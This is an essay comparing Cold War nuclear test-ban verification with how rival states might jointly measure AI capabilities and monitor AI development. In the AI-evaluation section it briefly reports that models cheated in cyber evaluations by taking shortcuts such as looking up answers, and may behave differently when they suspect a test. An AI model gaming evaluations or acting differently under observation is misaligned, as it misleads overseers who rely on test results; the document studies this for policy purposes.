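Verification is adequate when a government decides that it can accept the remaining uncertainty. Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* traces this judgment through the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. Daley takes from it the argument that monitoring capability alone cannot determine adequacy. The detection limits of instruments and the cost of evasion rule out some positions, but political leaders still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to take.

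The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) lists seven conclusions that British and American experts agreed on when they met in March 1962. One was that there seemed to be no prospect of identifying an event as an explosion by seismic means alone. American officials thought the conclusions gave no reason to change their demand for an international system, but the department warned its negotiators that Britain might still use the experts' report to support its own, more favourable view of monitoring from outside the Soviet Union. Even two close allies who agreed on the technical findings could therefore disagree about what verification a treaty needed.

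### A treaty without underground tests

In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, one covering all tests and one leaving out those underground. The Soviet Union rejected both, saying that inspections under the first would be used for spying and that the second would legalise underground testing. On 2 July 1963, with the talks on inspections deadlocked, Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban only on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not also demand a halt to underground tests.

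Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban and settle for a partial one. Carl Kaysen, a White House official on the team, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that they had expected to discuss a complete ban and that Kennedy had made clear he wanted a treaty. Frank Press went along to talk to Soviet seismologists, but his hosts said none were available. The negotiators dropped the comprehensive ban within days and initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. The treaty prohibits underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has no control posts, inspections or international monitoring organisation.

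The United States accepted this even though its own monitoring had large gaps. Nitze had told a Senate subcommittee the previous year that the country had "a very limited and unevaluated capability" to detect explosions in space. The country also had no way to prove that a test had taken place in a Soviet lake, and it could miss atmospheric explosions below 1 kt. American officials had called smaller gaps in underground monitoring unacceptable. One reason for the difference was that both militaries had less and less to learn from atmospheric tests and were losing interest in them, while the American military still wanted to test underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground testing programme one of their conditions for supporting the treaty, which the Senate approved in September by 80 votes to 19.

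### What later seismology found

By then seismologists were discovering that the first-motion rule, the basis of the 1958 network, was very unreliable. Seismic waves often emerge gradually from the background noise, so an analyst cannot tell whether the ground first moved up or down.

A better method relied on surface waves, which the Berkner panel had expected to be of only modest help. Underground explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes with the same P-wave magnitude. Seismologists can therefore help distinguish the two by comparing an event's P-wave magnitude with its surface-wave magnitude. One American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same P-wave magnitude would have had one of about 6.1. The difference is usually smaller. In one large set of Nevada events it was about 0.8 units, which means that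 the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times larger.

In 1963, James Brune and colleagues published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions, too late to affect the negotiations. Later work showed that depth or a location well out at sea would identify 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes. Comparing P-waves with surface waves could then classify the rest. These methods would have been good enough for a treaty with a 4.75 threshold, although the network needed more stations around the Soviet Union.

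The 1958 experts expected at most 100 earthquakes a year worldwide that would look like 5-kiloton explosions. In 1959, Romney expected at least that many in the Soviet Union and China alone. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number for those two countries turned out to be about zero, so the 1959 correction was less accurate than the estimate it replaced.

Yet the correction was right about Rainier, the explosion that had prompted it. The later Nevada formula gives Rainier a magnitude of 4.11, close to the corrected 4.06. American scientists were also right that first motion was harder to read than the 1958 experts had assumed. The revised forecast failed because it combined these improvements with a greatly exaggerated number of earthquakes and assumed that analysts would keep relying mainly on first motion. Correcting one input made the overall estimate worse because the errors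 in the 1958 estimate had partly cancelled each other out.

Richards and Zavales conclude that the Geneva system, if built, would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3. The United States had wanted magnitude 4, so the system would have detected signals about a tenth the size required. They base this judgement on the performance of later networks, including the one for the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, so it describes what the system could have become as seismology improved. Nobody could have honestly promised that performance in 1960, when the surface-wave method was still unproven. But a treaty with a provisional finding and a schedule for reviewing it could have benefited from the improvement.

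### Why there was no comprehensive ban

The technical dispute is the simplest explanation for the failure to agree on a comprehensive ban. Richards and Zavales think the belief that seismology was inadequate "helped strongly" to prevent such a ban, which the leaders of all three countries apparently wanted. Western demands fell as results came in from Vela, which supports this view. If Kennedy's advisers had known in 1963 how to use surface waves, they would have needed far fewer inspections, and perhaps none for larger explosions.

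But better seismology did not lead to a treaty. By the late 1960s American monitoring had reached the standard the government had wanted in 1963, yet governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the Limited Test Ban Treaty, about one a week. An article also called *The politics of verification* (1993) concludes that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring in later negotiations, and that feasibility was not the main obstacle. The doubts of 1963 may still have been sincere, because the methods were worse then.

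Domestic opposition explains more of the outcome in 1963. In January, Representative Craig Hosmer began organising Republicans against a treaty with only three inspections. He wanted to return to the American terms of 1958 and make them non-negotiable. He took those terms to mean 20 inspections and 19 internationally staffed posts. Senator Humphrey, who supported a ban, told other delegations in Geneva that the Senate would reject a quota of three. Even a deal at five or six might have failed, since many senators doubted that inspections would work and the military wanted to continue testing. Khrushchev said he also faced opposition from colleagues at home and from China, and could not make a second concession after telling them the first would be enough.

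Soviet secrecy is also part of the explanation. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds little reason to doubt that Soviet officials sincerely believed that inspection without disarmament was spying. Khrushchev's conditions fit this account. Inspectors would fly in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows, and could not carry cameras. But secrecy cannot have ruled out all inspections, since he was willing to accept three. Kennedy promised not to use inspections to gather other intelligence, though the U-2 flights had given Soviet officials good reason to doubt such promises.

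Soviet secrecy and opposition in the Senate probably left no number of inspections that both governments could accept in 1963. Technical uncertainty made the gap harder to close because it kept the American demand high and gave opponents a respectable reason to ask for more. Padilla Nervo, the Mexican delegate to the disarmament talks, had said in September 1962 that the quarrel over inspections was only the apparent cause of the deadlock. He blamed domestic politics, prestige, suspicion and the hope of gaining a military lead from more tests.

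### What the expert talks achieved

The 1958 report gave the diplomats something definite to negotiate. By the end of 1959 they had agreed on a preamble and seventeen treaty articles, more progress than in any other arms control negotiation since the Second World War. The Soviet Union had accepted foreign staff at control posts and, for a time, a yearly quota of inspections. The three powers stopped testing for almost three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that this halt lasted across two American presidencies, despite technical doubts and domestic pressure to resume testing.

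The expert talks may also have influenced what the 1963 treaty covered. The treaty banned tests in the three environments where experts from both sides had reached joint conclusions on detection: the atmosphere and the oceans in 1958, and space in 1959. It allowed only underground tests, on which the experts had failed to agree in 1959. The governments did not build the international networks the experts had recommended, so the talks cannot have made the treaty verifiable in the way their sponsors intended. The talks may still have helped persuade governments that banning tests in the other three environments was reasonable.

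## Repeated joint testing, 1976 to 1996

After 1963, diplomats in Geneva still invited seismologists to occasional meetings on test-ban verification. Two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left the July 1973 meeting convinced that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted one group of experts to work continuously, with a clear political mandate (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). Sweden proposed such a group. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the main forum for multilateral arms control talks, set it up on 22 July 1976 as the Group of Scientific Experts, which met for twenty years.

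### A standing group

The group's mandate was to specify an international monitoring system consisting of seismic stations, the links for sending their data, and the centres that would analyse it. The group did not have to say whether such a system would be good enough for a treaty, or how many inspections a treaty would need.

Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but soon joined, and its team included Ivan Pasechnik, who had argued with the Americans about seismographs in 1959. The chairmen were Swedish and the scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, was Norwegian. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how the group worked. Experts wrote informal papers, alone or with colleagues from other countries, and Ringdal combined them into a draft that everyone had to accept. This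 is an insider's account, since all three authors worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute.

The group also allowed for disagreement in the report on its first trial. Every country had to agree to the main text, but some appendices contained national findings that didn't need other countries' consent. In 1959 the experts had resorted to separate annexes because their talks had failed.

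The first full report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations. Each would routinely send a few basic measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude, and would send the far larger full recording only on request.

### Three worldwide trials

The group then tested its design, at first in small data exchanges in 1980 and 1981 and later in three large trials.

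| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October–December 1984 | April–June 1991 | January 1995–early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 49 by August 1996, about 60 by 2000 |
| Seismic stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Data sent | basic measurements | measurements and sections of recordings | continuous recordings from primary stations |

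In the first trial, stations sent their measurements over the network that weather services use. Only 74 per cent of the messages reached the data centres at first, and 83 per cent after resending, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). The rate was 96 per cent for Europe but 40 per cent for Peru. Some countries typed their messages by hand or used punched paper tape, and a few could hardly transmit. Analysts also struggled with the workload, which for the station at Scott Base in Antarctica included 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus.

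The instructions also proved unclear. Some participants did not know how to distinguish a "local" event from a "regional" one. This confusion did little harm in 1984 because the group could rewrite the instructions before anyone relied on them, whereas the ambiguity in the 1958 seismograph specification had surfaced only in the middle of a dispute. The group also recommended digital seismographs, weekly progress reports from each country, and at least six weeks of preparation instead of two.

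Exchanging full recordings required a political change. The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to move in small steps, and for years Soviet experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, a little over a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, said that exchanging recordings would make the system much more effective. Soviet experts began to travel, and by 1989 the group had agreed on a new design.

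The second trial covered 42 days of data and showed that this design had problems too. The Conference on Disarmament's progress report (1991) records that about a fifth of the signal detections arrived late. Half the stations were in or around Europe, while Africa and South America had few. More than half of the reported signals could not be matched to any event. The four data centres, in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and the Washington area, were supposed to agree on a common list of events, but only about 40 per cent of the events on the final lists had been reported by all four.

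The group concluded that the system should have a single data centre. The system also needed a better way to match signals to events, and NORSAR had developed one in 1989. In NORSAR's method, a computer covers the map with a grid and calculates when waves from an event at each grid point would reach each station. It then counts how many detections fit those times and declares an event where enough do. This avoids having to guess a location before searching for signals that support it.

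The third trial used this method at a single centre in Arlington, Virginia, and came close to full operation. By August 1996 it had 43 primary stations, instead of the 58 planned two years earlier. It also depended heavily on the United States, which paid for the centre at an estimated cost of $30 million a year.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In these trials, countries exchanged data mainly on natural earthquakes, and each ran its own stations. A private agreement went further in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place seismic stations near the Soviet and American nuclear test sites. American university scientists began recording in Kazakhstan that July and eventually had three stations roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. In 1962 the Soviet government had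 offered three sites for sealed automatic stations, but now it was accepting foreign scientists as well as their instruments.

The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes and, in 1987, chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. These recordings helped show how well the region's rock carried seismic waves, but they did not include Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had suspended testing when the project began, and after resuming in February 1987 it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each test. The project was therefore stronger evidence of a change in Soviet policy on access than of what the stations could detect. The restriction did not last long, and Hansen (1989) used recordings of recent Soviet nuclear explosions from four digital stations that IRIS, a consortium of American universities, had installed elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

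### The Joint Verification Experiment

Meanwhile, the two governments were arguing about whether the Soviet Union was complying with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kt. For years, some American officials suspected that Soviet tests were well above this limit.

The suspicion arose largely from geology. The Nevada test site lies in a young, active region where the underlying rock absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, stable rock that transmits the energy more efficiently. A permitted 150 kt explosion there has a magnitude of about 6.1, by the formula seismologists later published for Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get about 470 kt, more than three times the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference,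 but they could not be sure by how much without a Soviet explosion of known yield.

One solution, proposed by the American seismologist Otto Nuttli in 1986, was to measure the Lg wave, which travels through the earth's crust and so avoids much of the deeper rock that distorts the P-wave. NORSAR's scientists applied this method to recordings from their large array of seismometers in Norway. They found that explosions in the southern part of the Soviet site, where the suspect tests had taken place, produced unusually strong P-waves relative to their Lg waves. This suggested that the P-waves were strong because of the rock rather than the yield.

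The Reagan administration preferred to measure yield at the test site. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, describes the administration's case that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough and that the United States should use a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the near end, and electrical pulses show how quickly the cable shortens. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can estimate the yield from the speed. The method does not depend on the rock between the test site and a distant station, but foreign engineers have to be at the site before the explosion.

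In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Their yields were similar, but a small array in Norway recorded magnitudes of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one, a 63-fold difference in amplitude. Readings from a single location can exaggerate the difference because they also depend on the path the waves take. The later formulas, which rely on many stations, would give a gap of about 0.4 magnitude units.

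Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kt, close to the on-site measurements and well below the limit. They used surface waves and P-waves, with calibration curves that seismologists had derived before the explosion. The experiment was therefore a fair test of seismology, since nobody had adjusted the curves to fit the result. The Norwegian Lg reading was also consistent with the limit.

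Ringdal and colleagues report no further sign of controversy over yields, and consider their own Lg method more accurate than the usual P-wave estimates. One explosion could not calibrate every part of the Soviet site, but this one was in the southern area that had caused the suspicion. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in December 1990, with a new protocol that allowed measurements at the site of large tests. The experiment had therefore helped settle a dispute about facts and given the two governments a procedure they could write into a treaty.

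### From the trials to the 1996 treaty

Negotiations on a ban covering all nuclear tests began in Geneva in January 1994. The negotiators had already decided to take the group's work into account, and in March its members presented the plan for the third trial. The negotiators realised that they could adopt the trial's data centre almost directly. They chose most of their 50 primary seismic stations from those taking part in the trial. They also asked the group to propose an auxiliary network and, after small changes, settled on 120 stations. Primary stations send data continuously, while auxiliary stations send it on request so that analysts can locate an event more precisely.

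These 170 stations are the seismic part of the International Monitoring System of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The system also has 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 11 that monitor the oceans. The negotiators had no comparable joint trials of these other methods, so experts had to work out what each could do during the talks. They still designed all three networks in about two years. Joint trials were evidently not essential for every method, although the seismic trials had covered the hardest case, underground explosions.

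The negotiators also decided that each member state would judge for itself whether a suspicious event was a violation. The data centre, now in Vienna, locates events, filters out those that look natural by agreed criteria, and gives every member state the results and the raw data. No international body has to accuse a government, but states with few seismologists depend on the judgement of others.

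### How this differed from 1958

The most obvious difference was the amount of evidence. The 1958 experts had only the Rainier test, and Richards and Zavales point out that seismic data then consisted mostly of paper records rarely seen outside the institutions that owned them. The second trial alone collected about 65,000 signal detections and more than 80,000 sections of recordings in six weeks, and all the participants could study them. Most of these signals did not come from explosions, however. In 1991 the group noted that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event, the question that had divided the experts in 1959, although it considered this crucial for governments. It had spent fifteen years on detection and data exchange, where agreement was easier.

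The Geneva system would have needed foreign staff at its control posts to guard against tampering. Under the 1996 treaty, countries generally run the stations on their own territory, but the stations must meet common technical standards and the organisation in Vienna certifies them. Digital signatures show whether anyone has altered the data in transit. Other countries could therefore get reliable data without dozens of foreign staff at each site.

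The 1958 report had no procedure for revision, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts expected each trial to expose faults. Changing from four data centres to one did not embarrass any government, because none had based a treaty position on having four. The treaty likewise allows members to change the monitoring methods and networks once it is in force.

Finally, the Group of Scientific Experts was further from the negotiations than the 1958 experts, who had reported just before treaty talks began. For most of the group's existence, no test-ban treaty was being negotiated. It also outlasted one set of test-ban talks, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held from 1977 to 1980 without success. The separation was only partial, since governments appointed the experts and the Soviet team became more flexible only when Soviet policy changed.

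### A working network without a treaty in force

Twenty years passed between the group's creation and the treaty. Seismology does not explain most of this delay, because American monitoring had met Washington's 1963 standard before the group existed. The treaty became possible after the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing between 1990 and 1992. The group's work probably shortened the negotiations and improved the seismic network, but there is little sign that it caused the negotiations.

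The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It can enter into force only if 44 named countries ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time. The negotiators wanted to make sure every nuclear power joined, but the rule lets any one of the 44 block the treaty. The United States had paid for much of the third trial, yet its Senate voted against ratification in 1999, while the trial was still running. Eight of the required ratifications were missing in 2021, and Russia withdrew its own in 2023. In June 2026 the CTBTO (2026), which is building the network, still described its task as being ready for "when the Treaty enters into force".

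The network has operated even though the treaty is not in force. By late 2021 the organisation had certified 303 of its 337 planned stations and laboratories, and the network had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments can use the network to locate a suspicious event, but they cannot send inspectors to the site under the treaty until it is in force.

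## Measuring AI capability in ways rival states can accept

Seismologists in different countries could record the same earthquake and compare their readings. AI capabilities are harder to compare because they are observable only when someone gives a model a task.

### How a test produces a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can break into computer systems. The evaluator chooses tasks, writes instructions, gives the model tools such as a command line, and limits how much work it may do. The model attempts each task, usually several times. A person, a program or another AI model marks the attempts, and the evaluator combines the marks into a score. These choices can change the score, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to document them. The network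 is a group of government bodies that test AI.

The choice of tasks can change how capable a model appears. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest simulated company network. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models on real software and hardware, reports that the same model solved none of the firm's "elite" challenges. Both results can be right because the tasks differed. Astra also solved 39 per cent of Irregular's hard challenges but only 30 per cent of the medium ones, so the firm's ratings may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for this model.

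A model may also score well because its training data included the answers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had been trained on this material, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. New or secret questions work for one company but are harder for rival states to use, because a government that sees the questions could train its models on them, while one that doesn't has to trust the other side's test.

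Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and how fast AI appears to be improving. The Decoder reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 per cent (*UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*). *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen et al., 2026) therefore recommends reporting performance as a curve against computing budget and comparing models at the same budget. METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, considers a single score adequate only where extra spending makes little difference.

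Counting repeated attempts differently can have an even larger effect. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a task has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A business that needs reliable work would care about the lower figure, while a hacker who only has to succeed once would care about the higher one.

Evaluators also decide whether to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testing with safeguards on shows roughly what the public can do with the model, while testing with them off comes closer to showing what the developer or its government could do, which a rival state would want to know. Results are also hard to score because models sometimes take shortcuts, such as looking up the answer online. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Models may also behave differently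 when something in the task suggests that it is a test.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run, on the same questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the tests.

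One test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about a passage of text, some of which the passage cannot answer. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave. For example, a four-word answer that contains the correct two words has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, for an F1 score of 67. The institutes used the same broad strategy but wrote their own prompts:

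| Institute | Sample answers in the prompt | Instructions | Step-by-step reasoning | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | none | basic | no | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | basic | no | 77.5 |
| US | none | detailed | yes | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, more than twenty times the stated margins of error. Those margins cover only chance variation within one protocol, not the effect of choosing a different one. Neither institute made a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what the model can do. A state worried about a rival's model would care more about the American score, but even that is only a minimum, because another team might have written better instructions.

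Another gap did come from mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent, while the final British and American scores were 94.8 and 96.4. The institutes shared their code, jointly reviewed the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and limited their length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, so the test had caused more than 60 per cent of the errors first counted against the model.

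In 1959 the American and Soviet teams argued for weeks over seismographs and excluded stations before they sat down informally with the records. The three institutes started sharing their records within weeks, but they represented friendly governments with nothing at stake in the score. The pilot therefore shows that sharing code and transcripts can resolve this kind of discrepancy, though it provides little evidence about whether American and Chinese testers would agree to share them.

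### What the joint exercises found

The network has published two larger exercises since the pilot.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | results in July 2025 |
| Participants | US, UK, Singapore | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK | same nine as the second |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | four, anonymised |
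| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Subject | mathematics, reading, general knowledge | safeguards against harmful requests | data leaks, fraud, hacking |

The second exercise tested whether models would refuse harmful requests in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia independently repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent. Literal translation was a poor way to make tests comparable, since a translated prompt might still contain English names or refer to an unfamiliar culture. Human markers sometimes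 changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared human markers with two AI models used as judges on the fraud and data-leak tasks. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter. If a comparison of American and Chinese models relied on such judges, its results could therefore partly reflect how the judges mark rather than how the models perform.

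The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other. Some of their disputes were about values, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Rival governments would do better to start with tasks that have checkable answers.

Hacking tasks come closer to this, because the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on two sets of such tasks. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect on success in the main statistical analysis, which is encouraging for comparability, although it covers only two models. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did affect one model's performance. The detailed results show Model E getting worse at high temperatures, but the summary of findings and UK AISI's *International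 joint testing exercise* both name Model F. This is a small editing error between allies, but in 1959 a mismatch between two texts of the same report prolonged a dispute.

It was harder to decide which data to exclude when the test environment was faulty. Files were missing, internet connections failed, and one task gave the wrong file name. On one set of tasks, a keyword search found such faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. Seah and colleagues suggest that evaluators consider excluding tasks with recurring faults.

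That decision could nearly erase the difference between two models. In similar runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts and Model F in 56.5 per cent. By a rough calculation, dropping the failed attempts with faults would raise the scores to about 70 and 68 per cent. But keeping successful attempts that met the same faults would then inflate both scores, much as leaving out the stations that had missed the Rainier explosion raised its estimated magnitude. A government could honestly defend either dropping or keeping the failures, and would be tempted to choose whichever favoured its own model.

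The network's latest round, in Seoul in July 2026, was a meeting rather than a fourth test (UK AISI, 2026). The network completed its first guidance document at the same time. Under the guidance, evaluators should develop their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, so that they do not tune prompts to the questions used for the final score. The document does not cover how to interpret results and leaves tests of agents largely to other documents, although many of the most worrying recent results come from agents.

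### Testing Chinese models without China

China is not among the network's ten members and took part in none of the three exercises, although Mandarin was one of the languages in the second and third. There is no public record of a comparable exercise in which Chinese and American government testers ran the same evaluation together.

Western governments have instead tested Chinese models themselves. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails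 frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it achieved no full exploits on a separate set of 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models achieved 20.

These results may well be accurate, but Chinese officials would have grounds to question them. American and British testers chose the tasks and budgets, and the 2024 pilot shows how much the effort put into prompts can affect results. CAISI (2026) also says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Because Moonshot later released the model for anyone to download, a Chinese institute could repeat the assessment if the two governments shared the tests.

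### How quickly findings age

New data undercut the experts' 1958 estimate for underground explosions in less than five months, even though the rock in Nevada had not changed. A finding about the best available AI model can be correct when experts sign it and still be out of date soon afterwards, because the models themselves change.

UK AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Doubling every eight months implies growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, while doubling every 4.7 months implies a factor of 5.9. A negotiator who had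 relied on the November figure would have had to about double their one-year growth forecast three months later.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended test network. UK AISI reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the model later finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance, but a joint finding would still have to specify the exact model version.

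On 1 December UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a much better protected network, in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network. The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. The result is still meaningful because the models had to do original security research to get through. But it does not show how often they would succeed from the intended starting point, so rival governments would probably want a corrected run before they signed a finding.

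The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. While preparing Astra, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model was at this level. Treating a model as dangerous until tests rule that out is a policy choice, and another government might want proof of the danger first.

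Findings about method can also become outdated. The third joint exercise found almost no benefit in raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million, though Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models. Within a year, UK AISI was letting newer models use up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", and its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. If experts had written the 2025 limit into an agreement, tests under it would have underestimated newer models.

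### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

AI companies hold some of the best evidence about AI capability. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up too.

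Readers therefore have METR's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. They have some reason to trust METR, because it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May 2026 METR wrote that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a staff survey. METR's reviewers try to mark each place in the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where they relied on evidence that readers cannot see. METR had also read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risks in March and discussed the redactions in its review. An outside reviewer can therefore tell readers whether the missing material would change the conclusions, without publishing it.

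This arrangement depends on a reviewer that everyone trusts. METR is American, needs the companies' cooperation to see their data, and belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety, so Chinese officials would have less reason to trust its findings. They also could not expect to see the evidence themselves, because Anthropic withheld it to keep it from other developers, some of which are Chinese. The American government created the same difficulty in 1959 by keeping the theory of decoupling secret.

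### What rivals could establish together now

Rival states could start with open-weight models, which both sides can run on their own computers. Each side could nominate some models, and both could test all of them on the same automatically marked tasks, at several computing budgets. They would then exchange code and full transcripts. Like the Joint Verification Experiment's comparison of yield estimates, these tests could show how far apart two competent teams' results are likely to be, which would give both governments a realistic margin of error for capability scores.

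They could also agree on what a model has done at least once. If a model breaks into a test network, the other side can check the transcript and repeat the attack. A failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or a larger budget. Joint findings about what a model can do would therefore be firmer than findings about what it cannot do, although a government worried about a rival would often want to know the limits of the rival's model.

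Hacking would be a risky subject for the first joint tests. OpenAI reports that Astra found two previously unknown software flaws during its evaluation, and a joint test would have given both governments the chance to exploit them. Tests of mathematics and ordinary programming would be safer, though less informative about the dangers governments most want to limit.

Open models also lag behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 UK AISI found that the leading Chinese open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and it warned that the gap might not stay that small. A rival state would need the developer's cooperation to test the strongest closed models with their safeguards off. It would need still more access to test unreleased models or to measure how much AI is speeding up a company's research. Neither the American nor the Chinese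 government now offers the other's testers such access.

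## Establishing what monitoring of AI development can detect

Testers can only evaluate a model that someone gives them, so before accepting a limit on AI, a government would also want to know whether its rival could train a large model without declaring it. The seismologists of 1958 could detect many underground events that they could not identify. Evidence so far suggests that AI monitoring has the opposite problem, because researchers can often tell what a known chip is doing but might not find a small group of hidden chips.

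### The facts a baseline would need

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and follows the rules, and looking for undeclared work at both known and hidden data centres. Finding a hidden data centre is a detection problem, while the rest is mostly identification because inspectors already know where the chips are.

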